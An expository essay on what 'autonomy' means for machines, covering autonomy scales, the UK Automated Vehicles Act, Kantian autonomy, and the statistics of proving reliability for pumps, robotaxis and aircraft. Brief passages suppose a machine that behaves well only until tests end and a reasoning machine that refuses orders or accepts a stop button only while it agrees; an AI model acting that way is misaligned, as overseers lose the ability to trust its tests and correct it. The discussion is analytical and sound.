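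Capability and autonomy can also come apart in the other direction. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can do nothing except use a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy, in their terms, and few powers. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes, ties the two more closely together, with higher levels of autonomy becoming possible as AI grows more capable. (The names are easy to confuse. In Morris and colleagues' scale the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2, and people call on it for advice. In Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, and the agent does the calling.)

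A scale of supervision is useful in risk management. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies classify the agents they build, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. This rule would flag an unreliable machine that runs unsupervised, which a ranking by reliability would put last.

Measuring the level from behaviour is harder. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to test autonomy separately from capability. *Defining AI Agents* follows them and recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests. But an agent may ask for help because its developers require it to or because it is stuck. A simple count of requests doesn't separate the two, and neither does neglect time.

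Another difficulty is that the "user" can itself be an AI. If one program directs every step that a second program takes, the second is at Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even though no person is involved in anything it does. People have handed over control of the whole task, but someone can see this only by tracing the chain of programs up to the first human.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

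SAE International strongly discourages using "control" without qualification as well. Engineers and lawyers mean different things by it, and a statement that the driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. Researchers who study how drivers and automated cars share the driving avoid some of this confusion by separating four concepts:

- Ability is having the means and skill to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes having enough time.
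- Authority is what a person or machine may do.
- Control is actual influence over what happens.
- Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns beforehand, and for which a person may take the blame afterwards.

No one should be given authority to do what they are unable to do, or be held responsible for what they lack the authority or ability to do. Ability and authority make control possible but don't guarantee it, because a person who has both may still not act.

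The infusion pump's error rate measures its ability, and the confirmation rule limits its authority. Dropping the rule increases the pump's authority without changing its ability, so the worse pump ends up with more authority than it can use well. If the hospital keeps the rule for the better pump, that pump has less authority than it could use well. This is the safer mistake, although the nurse has to make a great many confirmations.

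Control can pass from a person to a machine without any change in the rules. A nurse who reads each dose before confirming it shares control with the pump. If she starts confirming doses without reading them, she still has the authority to refuse one, but the pump alone determines what the patient gets. A definition of autonomy based on authority must therefore also account for what people actually do.

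People may remain responsible for a task after a machine takes control of it. If the hospital lets the pump act alone but still holds the nurse answerable for every wrong dose, she has a duty she can't fulfil. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) found that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Since a pump can't take the blame in any useful sense, its share of responsibility falls on people, typically the manufacturer for building it properly and the hospital for using it properly.

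People can also give a machine the authority to change who is in control. The hospital could let the pump act alone whenever no nurse responds within a minute. On a quiet day, this pump would behave exactly like one that always waits for a nurse. On a busy night, it would switch from level 5 on Sheridan's scale to level 7 when the nurses are least able to notice. Neither level describes the arrangement, because the pump is allowed to switch between them.

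A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how transferring only part of a task to a machine can be dangerous. An Uber test car was driving itself with a safety driver on board when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Wheeler's account of the preliminary investigation, the software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it determined that the car had to brake hard. But the engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make it behave erratically.

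The engineers had a reasonable motive for not letting the software make emergency stops, which it wasn't reliable enough to do. But the software still controlled steering and speed in normal driving, and only the safety driver could make an emergency stop, the one action that might have helped in the last second. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the car" as a whole had control.

### Landmines and thermostats

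A soldier who buries a landmine gives up control over when it explodes. Nobody approves the explosion, is told about it, or can veto it, which looks like level 10 on Sheridan's scale. A thermostat controls a boiler all winter in a similar way, although its owner can turn the dial. If handing over control is enough for autonomy, both devices are highly autonomous, and the landmine is more autonomous than a self-driving car with a brake pedal.

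A defender could accept this, as Goodrich and colleagues accept their thermostat's perfect score. Describing a landmine as highly autonomous even has some merit for safety purposes, since much of the danger comes from no one being able to call it off.

Another answer is that nobody delegated a decision to the mine, because the soldier had already decided that it should explode under any sufficient weight. That seems right about the mine, which has nothing to choose between. It is less clear for a machine with a thousand such rules. Its designers also settled every response in advance, but they may be unable to predict which one it will give.

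The Defense Science Board adds a condition about capability, which it uses to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones that only follow rules. An autonomous system must choose its course of action using its knowledge and understanding of the world, itself and the situation. Ordinary landmines and thermostats don't meet this condition, but the networks of smart mines that the Board imagines for blockades, which would tell fishing vessels from warships, might.

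The condition needs a generous reading, because every computer program follows rules in some sense. A chess program never deviates from its code, yet it composes and compares possible lines of play. The Board must mean rules that fix the behaviour directly, such as "explode when someone steps on the plate", rather than rules for working out what to do, though the boundary between the two is vague.

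By adding the condition, the Board concedes that permission alone doesn't make a machine autonomous. But the condition is about what kind of ability a machine has, while the reliability view is about how often it succeeds. A weapon that plans several attacks and regularly picks the wrong one could meet the condition, even though a thermostat that never fails doesn't.

Other conditions of this kind have even less to do with success. Wheeler draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who measured autonomy by how far a system's behaviour comes from its own experience, how far the system generates the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and whether it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. A thermostat scores nothing on any of these, however reliable it is, so it does not count as autonomous on Boden's account.

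The Board's definition does require some reliability, because it uses the word "knowledge". A smart mine that could tell fishing boats from warships no better than chance would not be selecting targets based on knowledge. It would need to be right often enough for its choices to depend on which kind of vessel was in front of it. Reliability beyond that minimum would make the mine a better weapon without making it more autonomous under this definition.

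Wheeler appears to concede more, because he says even the milder kind of autonomy requires a machine to classify things reliably by the categories that matter ethically to people. A weapon, for example, would have to distinguish combatants from civilians. He worries about image-recognition networks that stop recognizing a car after changes to a few pixels that no human would notice. If reliable classification were part of his definition, the Uber car would not have been even mildly autonomous, because it failed to classify a pedestrian. Yet he uses that car as an example of mild autonomy. His requirement makes more sense as a condition for handing over control responsibly, which a defender of the transfer view can accept.

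Because of the capability condition, the definition can miss dangerous machines. An infusion pump might read its doses from a fixed table, allow no deviation and run without a nurse. The Board would call it automated rather than autonomous. If the table is wrong, the pump will give the wrong dose at every adjustment, yet a hospital that required special approval only for autonomous pumps would not have required it for this one. US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, in the version that Wheeler quotes, has no capability condition. It classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

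## Views that keep both meanings or reject both

One response to the dispute is to accept both meanings and keep them separate. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that everyday speech already has both. French speakers call a person *autonome* if they can live without a carer, which is self-sufficiency, while a region is autonomous if it runs its own affairs, which is self-directedness. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, since removing its supervisor doesn't make it competent, and someone still has to let a competent machine act.

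### Four corners of a chart

Bradshaw and colleagues draw a chart with self-sufficiency running from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top, and name a typical problem for each corner. At the bottom left, a machine that can do little and is allowed to do little is a burden on its operators. At the bottom right is under-reliance, where the machine could do the job but people don't let it. At the top left is over-trust, where people let a machine do what it can't do well. At the top right, the machine is both capable and free to act, and the usual problem is that the people around it don't understand it. The infusion pump that rarely errs but waits for a nurse sits at the bottom right, and the one that gets one dose in a hundred wrong and acts alone sits at the top left.

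Military drones of the early 2010s fit the burden corner. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had expected about 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85, day and night. Some of this labour was probably avoidable, because the Board found that the services underused software for take-off, landing and route-following that already worked. To that extent, the drones belonged a little further to the right.

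Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's early Mars rovers as their example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but the consequences of failure would have been severe, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues treat under-reliance as an error, but whether it is one depends on quantities that the chart leaves out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rover does twice as much science per day when it drives itself but runs a 1% risk each day of getting stuck for good, while supervised driving carries no risk. The better choice then depends on the length of the mission, even though the rover is equally self-sufficient whatever the length. On a 90-day mission, the self-driving rover would work for about 60 days on average, worth 119 supervised days, so NASA should let it drive. On a 300-day mission, it would work for about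 95 days on average, worth 190 supervised days, so the engineers should stay in charge.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe is a case of over-trust, because it was allowed to drive at normal speed but could not make an emergency stop. Wheeler adds that Uber had switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency braking to prevent conflicts with its own technology. The car had a safety driver, which nominally keeps it from the very top of the chart.

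The autopilot of the Airbus A320, which can fly a descent very precisely, is a good candidate for the top right corner. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. The usual explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a different mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. As far as anyone knows, the autopilot did what the crew had set it to do. David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, uses the term "strong silent automation" for machines that do their work well but give people too few signs of what they are doing or will do next.

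On this account, designers should give a machine more freedom as it becomes more capable. The crash near Strasbourg suggests that this isn't enough, because a machine whose authority matches its abilities can still kill people who misread it.

A machine's place on the chart also depends on its surroundings. A home thermostat is both self-sufficient and self-directed at its one small task, at least until it drifts out of calibration. The same thermostat would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, so it would move from the top right of the chart to the top left, even though nobody had broken it or given it more authority. In a safety-critical machine, such a move is more worrying than a change in the rules because it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

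### Autonomy granted and autonomy well used

Writers on AI risk have drawn the same distinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine five properties that help an AI system affect the world: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They treat autonomy as an engineering and deployment property that implies nothing about consciousness, and they separate the degree of autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system exercises it. A system may have broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks, or be highly capable but work under close supervision.

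On Bradshaw and colleagues' chart, these two systems would be cases of over-trust and under-reliance. But close supervision of a capable system looks much less like a mistake in a paper about catastrophe. The chart compares a machine with a job that its owner wants done, so greater capability can only make it fit for more freedom. For Sienicki and Sienicki, capability can itself add to the danger, for example because a system with little autonomy can still help someone who means harm. They express the worry as a difference:

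gap = capability of AI systems − capacity of people and institutions to control them

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is shorthand and can't be calculated. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have started with a margin. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements.

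Still, it corrects the chart on one point, which is that reliability favours handing over control only when the machine reliably does what people want. NASA has a reason to supervise a rover less if it gets better at avoiding rocks, but the owner of an AI agent that gets better at breaking into computers may have a reason to supervise it more, even if it fails less often at whatever it attempts.

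### Both meanings in one statute

The British Parliament kept both meanings in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and gave each its own clause. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, and not an individual, controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This definition does not depend on how well the vehicle drives. On a literal reading, a car that holds its lane and speed while its driver sleeps is travelling autonomously, even if it eventually crashes.

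Performance comes in through what the Act calls the self-driving test, which has two conditions:

- Someone must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously.
- The vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister has to apply the test to particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways but fail in towns.

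A car can therefore have too little autonomy in either sense. Even a car that drives well has too little transferred control if its maker designed it only for use with a driver watching the road. A car built to drive alone falls short on reliable performance if it drives badly.

Somebody still has to decide how safe automated vehicles must be. The Act requires the minister to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade association, describes ten draft principles that refer to observable driving behaviour and contain no numerical targets. techUK supports this choice but asks for more guidance on what the principles mean in practice. Without a number, a manufacturer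 can't use the formula for R(t) to work out whether its car is safe enough.

This part of the Act is not yet in force. The official text, with changes up to 12 June 2026, still labels all of Part 1 "prospective". The minister may not authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles, which they had not done by October 2026. Other parts are further along. In April, the minister Simon Lightwood announced regulations under which operators can apply for permits to run self-driving passenger services, and called this a key step in implementing the Act (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). The government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

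Restrictions on advertising will come first. From 7 January 2027, sellers may use words such as "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless" only for authorised vehicles, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains. Offenders face fines or up to two years in prison. If the minister has authorised no vehicle by then, dealers will not be allowed to call any car autonomous. The rule also gives "autonomous" a second meaning under the same Act. In section 1, the word concerns only who controls the vehicle and who keeps watch, but in an advertisement it will imply that the car has passed the whole test, including the part about safety.

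### The case for dropping the question

The Defense Science Board's advice in 2012 was to stop arguing about definitions. It had watched the US military services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on competing definitions of autonomy, and it recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy altogether. (Giving up definitions is harder than it sounds. The same report counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, and four years later the Board published the definition based on delegation that the transfer view relies on.)

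The Board objects to levels mainly because a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once. A drone may hold its course by itself while one person studies the images and another decides what to look at next, and ten minutes later the work may be divided differently. The drone is at several levels at once, so a single level for the whole aircraft doesn't describe it. Parasuraman and colleagues had already dealt with much of this problem. They gave each stage of a task its own level, and they also allowed the levels to vary with the demands of the situation while the machine is in use, which they called adaptive automation. The Board's objection therefore applies mainly to schemes that give a whole machine one fixed level.

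Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels don't always have a clear order. A machine may be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, and a single scale can't show both. The bad pump that acts alone is more self-directed than the good pump that waits for a nurse, but less self-sufficient, so it isn't obvious which is at the higher level.

The Board also blames levels for bad engineering. If a program's goal is to reach the next level, its engineers add functions to the computer and pay too little attention to how people will work with it. The resulting system performs well in expected conditions but breaks down in others, and the military has to fill the gaps with extra staff. The Board wants designers to examine instead who in the chain of command uses each capability, how the division of work changes between phases of a mission, and what the design gives up. For example, a route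 planner that finds the best path through known terrain may adapt badly when the terrain turns out to be different.

This advice rests on the Board's view that autonomy belongs to the combination of people and machines. The Board tells commanders that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point with a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous. He depends on his team for anything one person can't do, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. They describe autonomy as an idealised account of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, so nobody can buy it as a component and install it.

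The best argument for this view is that automating a task changes the tasks that remain. Suppose the hospital lets the better infusion pump set doses without confirmation. The nurse saves time, but confirming doses also made her look at the patient's blood pressure every five minutes, and now she may not notice that it has been drifting for an hour. She needs another way to notice, such as a display or an alarm, and someone has to check that it works. The risk to the patient may have gone up or down, even though the pump's error rate hasn't changed.

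The argument is weaker when people are barely involved in the work. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that some factory jobs are like this. They also describe NASA's Remote Agent, software that engineers designed to direct distant spacecraft because signals from Earth would arrive too late for urgent problems. People still chose such a spacecraft's mission and could study its data afterwards, but when it had to handle a fault, its own abilities mattered far more than its place in a team.

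Bradshaw and colleagues' position also contains some tension, since their chart places machines by two properties, but they later argue that autonomy is not a property of machines at all. These are consistent if each point on the chart stands for a machine doing a certain job among certain people. A manufacturer then can't give a machine's position on the chart without specifying the job and the people.

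### Why regulators still need categories

A regulator can accept all of this and still need categories, because some questions require a yes or no answer. Designers can divide the work between person and machine in many ways and change the division from minute to minute, but the person in the driver's seat has to know whether she may stop watching the road. After a crash, a court has to decide whether she should have been watching.

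The British Act's categories avoid several of the Board's objections. Each authorisation from the minister names a feature of the car rather than giving the car a level. It specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over. One car may have several such features, as long as it is possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment. The car can therefore fall under different rules on the same journey, as the Board's drone would.

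The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an organisation responsible for keeping it up to the self-driving test, and it allows the minister to require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems on journeys without a user-in-charge. This fits Bradshaw and colleagues' view that only people can be responsible for outcomes. It also goes some way towards treating the car as part of a larger system, though assigning duties does not involve studying how the parts work together.

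So the Board's advice is good for people who design machines and much less so for people who license them. But the two groups can't ignore each other. If journeys without a user-in-charge are more profitable, manufacturers will design for that category and may neglect the remote staff who have to help a stranded car. The Board blamed levels for this kind of neglect.

### Learning, self-organisation and reflection

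Some philosophers think that a machine could be perfectly reliable, act without any supervision, and still not govern itself. Bradshaw and colleagues mention a similar proposal from computer science, by Michael Luck and colleagues, that a machine is autonomous only if it generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues classify this as a form of self-sufficiency, but it looks more like a third dimension of autonomy, because a machine could choose its own goals and be very bad at reaching them.

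Boden's account has three dimensions: learning from experience, self-organisation, and reflection on one's own mechanisms. A thermostat scores zero on all three. Two machines that learn may come to react differently to the same event, even if they were identical on delivery. Wheeler illustrates self-organisation with Craig Reynolds's simulated birds. Each bird avoids getting too close to its neighbours or too far from them and roughly matches their speed. The flock stays together and flies around obstacles, although nothing directs it as a whole. On this account, the higher a machine scores on each dimension, the more autonomous it is, however closely people supervise it.

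Boden's account matters for safety, mainly because of learning. Engineers estimate a failure rate by testing some units and assuming that the others are alike. The British Act depends on a similar assumption. The minister may authorise a whole type of vehicle at once, but must describe the type so that one assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it. If each car kept learning from its own journeys, the assessment would gradually stop applying to any of them. A car that could rewrite its own mechanisms would raise the same problem sooner.

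A machine that learns from experience can also learn the wrong thing. Wheeler repeats a well-known story, which may not be true, about a network that was trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of its pictures of enemy tanks had cloudy skies, so it learned to recognise clouds instead. By Boden's standard, such a network would be more autonomous than a hand-written program that identified the tanks correctly, because it had learned. A high score on her scale therefore isn't evidence of quality, and it gives a safety assessor a reason to test more often.

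Wheeler thinks that even a machine with high scores on all three dimensions could fall short of full autonomy, because it might still have no life-plan of its own. He doesn't rule out machines having one. A smaller step would be a machine that takes on new values and desires in response to evidence. He cites neuroscience work by Niker and colleagues suggesting that human brains do this through Bayesian inference, which AI researchers have long used.

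### Machines that act for reasons

Immanuel Kant's account of autonomy, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is more demanding in another way. For Kant, a will is autonomous if it follows a law that it gives itself through reason, and heteronomous if the law comes from elsewhere, such as another person's command or its own appetites. By this standard, an autonomous machine would have to act for reasons. An autonomous infusion pump would treat a fall in blood pressure as a reason to give a larger dose, and it could ask whether the doctor's target was worth pursuing. An ordinary pump responds to the fall because engineers built it to, and it can't question the target, so it is heteronomous even if it never makes a mistake and no one supervises it.

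The difference between the two pumps doesn't matter to the patient as long as they deliver the same doses. It can matter when someone gives the wrong order, because a machine that acts for reasons might refuse. Refusal would be welcome if a commander told a weapon to attack civilians, but alarming if a nurse told a pump to stop. Engineers can build refusals into ordinary machines too, but they have to choose the cases beforehand.

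Instead of refusing, a Kantian machine might accept a stop button. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, observes that a sensible agent sometimes gives up control on purpose, for instance by reacting to sudden danger without deliberating, and the machine might have similar grounds for accepting the button. Its owners would then depend on it continuing to agree with them.

The Kantian account changes little about how to make today's pumps, cars and drones safe, but it does bear on blame. Wheeler denies that a self-driving car is the kind of agent anyone could hold responsible, and the Kantian account supports him, since the car can't weigh the reasons it would have to answer for.

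Wheeler ends by suggesting, in what he calls a speculative proposal, that more autonomy of the demanding kind might make machines safer. A weapon or car that understood what its actions do to sentient beings, and that shaped its plans out of empathy for them, would be less likely to cause harm unknowingly. He adds that the plans must not be those of a psychopath, and that some researchers doubt that anyone can build such a machine. Assessors would also have difficulty checking the machine's values, because most of their evidence would come from its behaviour in tests, and a machine that understood people well but cared nothing for them could behave perfectly until the tests ended.

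## Can reliability be proven before control is handed over?

A hospital can gather some evidence that an infusion pump is reliable before letting it act without a nurse. While nurses still confirm every dose, the hospital can count how often they have to correct one. If the target is at most one wrong dose in 10,000, about 30,000 correct doses in a row are good evidence that the pump meets it. A ward with forty pumps delivers that many in under three days. By the same calculation, gathering the evidence would take years for a car and millennia for an airliner.

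### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate. By the formula for R(t), the probability that it gets through a test of length n without failing is exp(−rate × n). The assessor wants a test so long that a machine at the highest acceptable rate would pass it only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It gives

exp(−rate × n) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / rate ≈ 3 / rate

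where n can be in hours, miles or demands. The 95% describes the test and not the machine, so a machine that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this to cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. The table also includes the pump and the aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

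| What the test should show | Highest acceptable rate | Test without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gives the right dose | 1 in 10,000 doses | 30,000 doses | 2.6 days with forty pumps |
| Car injures no more people than human drivers do | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
| Car kills no more people than human drivers do | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
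| Aircraft system has no catastrophic failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years with 1,000 copies |

The times for cars assume that they drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The pump's figure is slightly too low, because a nurse who misses one wrong dose in ten will leave some failures uncounted. Correcting for this raises the number of test doses to about 33,000. The test should also include many patients, since thousands of similar adjustments for one patient are weak evidence of how the pump will perform for another.

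A good machine can easily fail such a test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without killing anyone. The assessor can continue the test after a death, but then needs 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence, or about 1.6 billion if there are ten deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles if the car is about as deadly as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Measuring a safer car's death rate this precisely would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

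*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares similar estimates by RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They range from 5 billion to 30 billion miles, depending on how large an improvement over human drivers the test has to show. The paper criticises all three for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated without that distribution.

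### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA Langley engineers Butler and Finelli, concludes that no statistical method can show that software meets the aviation target. It considers and rejects two ways of shortening the test.

One approach was to extrapolate from earlier failures. As programmers fix faults, failures become rarer, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between them. But a curve fitted to gaps of hundreds or thousands of hours is a poor basis for predicting gaps of a billion hours. Butler and Finelli found that such models still require too much testing.

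The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if each version shares one in a thousand of its failures with another version, the system fails about once in 67 million hours, fifteen times too often. Engineers would again need billions of hours of testing to rule that out, and Butler and Finelli did not consider the arguments for independence strong enough to replace the testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested for independence in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same parts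 of a problem difficult.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with an opinion and revises it as evidence comes in. For an assessor who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for T hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

T / (T + t)

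After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance that it will run another billion is one in a million. An assessor who ends up confident that it will run a billion hours without failure must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

These results are old, but nobody has refuted them. In December 2025, the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote on a system safety mailing list that Kalra and Paddock's paper was dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that its questions and calculations were not at all dated. He was disappointed only that the paper didn't mention Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same argument for aircraft more than twenty years earlier.

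Statistical testing can still support more modest claims. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, and that a laboratory test can demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands, the target for the shutdown software at Sizewell B. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability wherever they can. Standards are unlikely to require measurement because it isn't practical in every case, so a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

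### What the robotaxi record shows

Driverless fleets are now larger than Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, was driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025 with nobody at the wheel. At that pace, 275 million miles take less than three years. However, most of these miles come from a commercial service, so the car already has control while the evidence is being collected. Test miles with a safety driver are safer to collect but harder to interpret, because after each takeover the developer has to estimate whether the car would have crashed.

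The best peer-reviewed evidence is a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo. The study compares the crashes Waymo had to report to the federal regulator over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% rarer than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag inflated were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common.

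A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles, 92% fewer than the about 26 expected from human drivers. If the 26 is treated as exact, the interval for that reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 72% to 99%.

Waymo's involvement in both studies is a reason for some caution, though mileage and crash reports are public. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a robotaxi may beat it without being safer than a sober driver in a new car. But people often don't report minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock mention an estimate that accounts for this by raising the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. These details can't easily explain reductions this large, and the case is strong that these cars did better than human drivers on injuries, on those roads in those years.

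The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a fleet exactly as deadly as they are would have had a 54% chance of causing none. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles, for which the corresponding figures are 1.4 deaths and 25%. (The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so these are only rough guides to city streets.)

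People have also died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. It would be odd to count this as a failure of the Waymo, but a comparison with human drivers that excludes it must also exclude similar crashes from their record.

Only more miles of driving can show whether robotaxis have a low death rate, though one could infer it from their low injury rate. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, and if the ratio is similar for robotaxis, they are probably saving lives already. But a machine might avoid nearly all the small mistakes that people make and occasionally make a terrible one that a person wouldn't.

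### Software updates and new cities

The calculation assumes that the machine on the road next year will be the same as the one that was tested, but companies update their cars' software frequently. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every month puts fewer than 9 million miles on each version. That can be enough to show that a version injures no more people than human drivers do, but it is far too little to show that it kills no more. The company can combine the miles from all versions only if it assumes that no update made the car more dangerous, which is what an assessor wants to find out. Harel and Marron (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, worry that companies might release updates without adequate testing.

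Freezing the software would keep the evidence from past miles valid, but it would leave known faults unfixed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The problem didn't appear in crash figures because the cars hadn't hit any children. An update that fixes such a fault is worth having, even though it makes past miles weaker statistical evidence of the new software's reliability.

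New cities cause a similar difficulty because they change what the car encounters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has driven 50 million miles in sunny cities and adds 1 million in a snowy one, where it crashes five times as often per mile. Its overall crash rate rises by only 8%, which is easy to mistake for chance. The fleet's average would understate the risk in the snowy city, so an assessor has to look at that city separately, starting again with few miles. Evidence from the other cities still helps, since much of driving is the same everywhere, but how much it helps depends on an engineering judgement about how similar the cities are.

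### Reliability is not safety

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 during its descent. The lander sent no data on the way down, so investigators had to reconstruct the most probable cause. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, their sensors probably gave a brief signal that normally meant touchdown, and the software stored it. At 40 metres, where the software was supposed to start using the sensors, it treated the stored signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour.

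Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses this case to argue that reliability and safety are different properties. Engineers knew that the legs could produce a false signal as they unfolded, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore it. The legs and the software both performed their specified functions, so both met the definition of reliability. The accident came from the way they interacted, and more tests of either part against its own specification would not have prevented it.

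Reliability and safety can conflict. If a delivery robot stops whenever it is unsure, having it stop less often could make it more reliable at its job but less safe.

Leveson therefore works backwards from the harm. In her method, STPA, engineers treat safety as a problem of control and examine each command a system can give. They ask whether it would be dangerous to omit the command, to give it when it isn't needed, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the lander, shutting down the engines too early would be an obvious danger. Engineers then look for anything that could make the software do so, including a false signal from the legs. They may still overlook a cause, but their search includes causes other than broken parts.

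*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) gives the example of four self-driving cars that arrive at a four-way stop. Each obeys the traffic rules by giving way to another, so they all wait forever.

Leveson's argument is most damaging to claims about parts and specifications, and less so to the robotaxi figures, because these count injuries directly. If two parts of a car interact dangerously and someone gets hurt, the crash is in the data even if neither part failed. But these figures record injuries only after they happen, while a hazard analysis can be done before the first journey.

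### Safety cases and staged release

If no single test is sufficient, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The six British regulatory and assurance bodies that met in Manchester expected a safety case for inspection robots. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, it should cover both normal and fallback operation, include tests in simulation and in the real world, and demonstrate that the safety system is independent of the AI. It should also state its assumptions explicitly. For a robot that photographs a room with radioactive material, these include a detailed map of inspection points and a stable level of radiation. If the radiation rises, the argument no longer holds, even though the robot has not changed.

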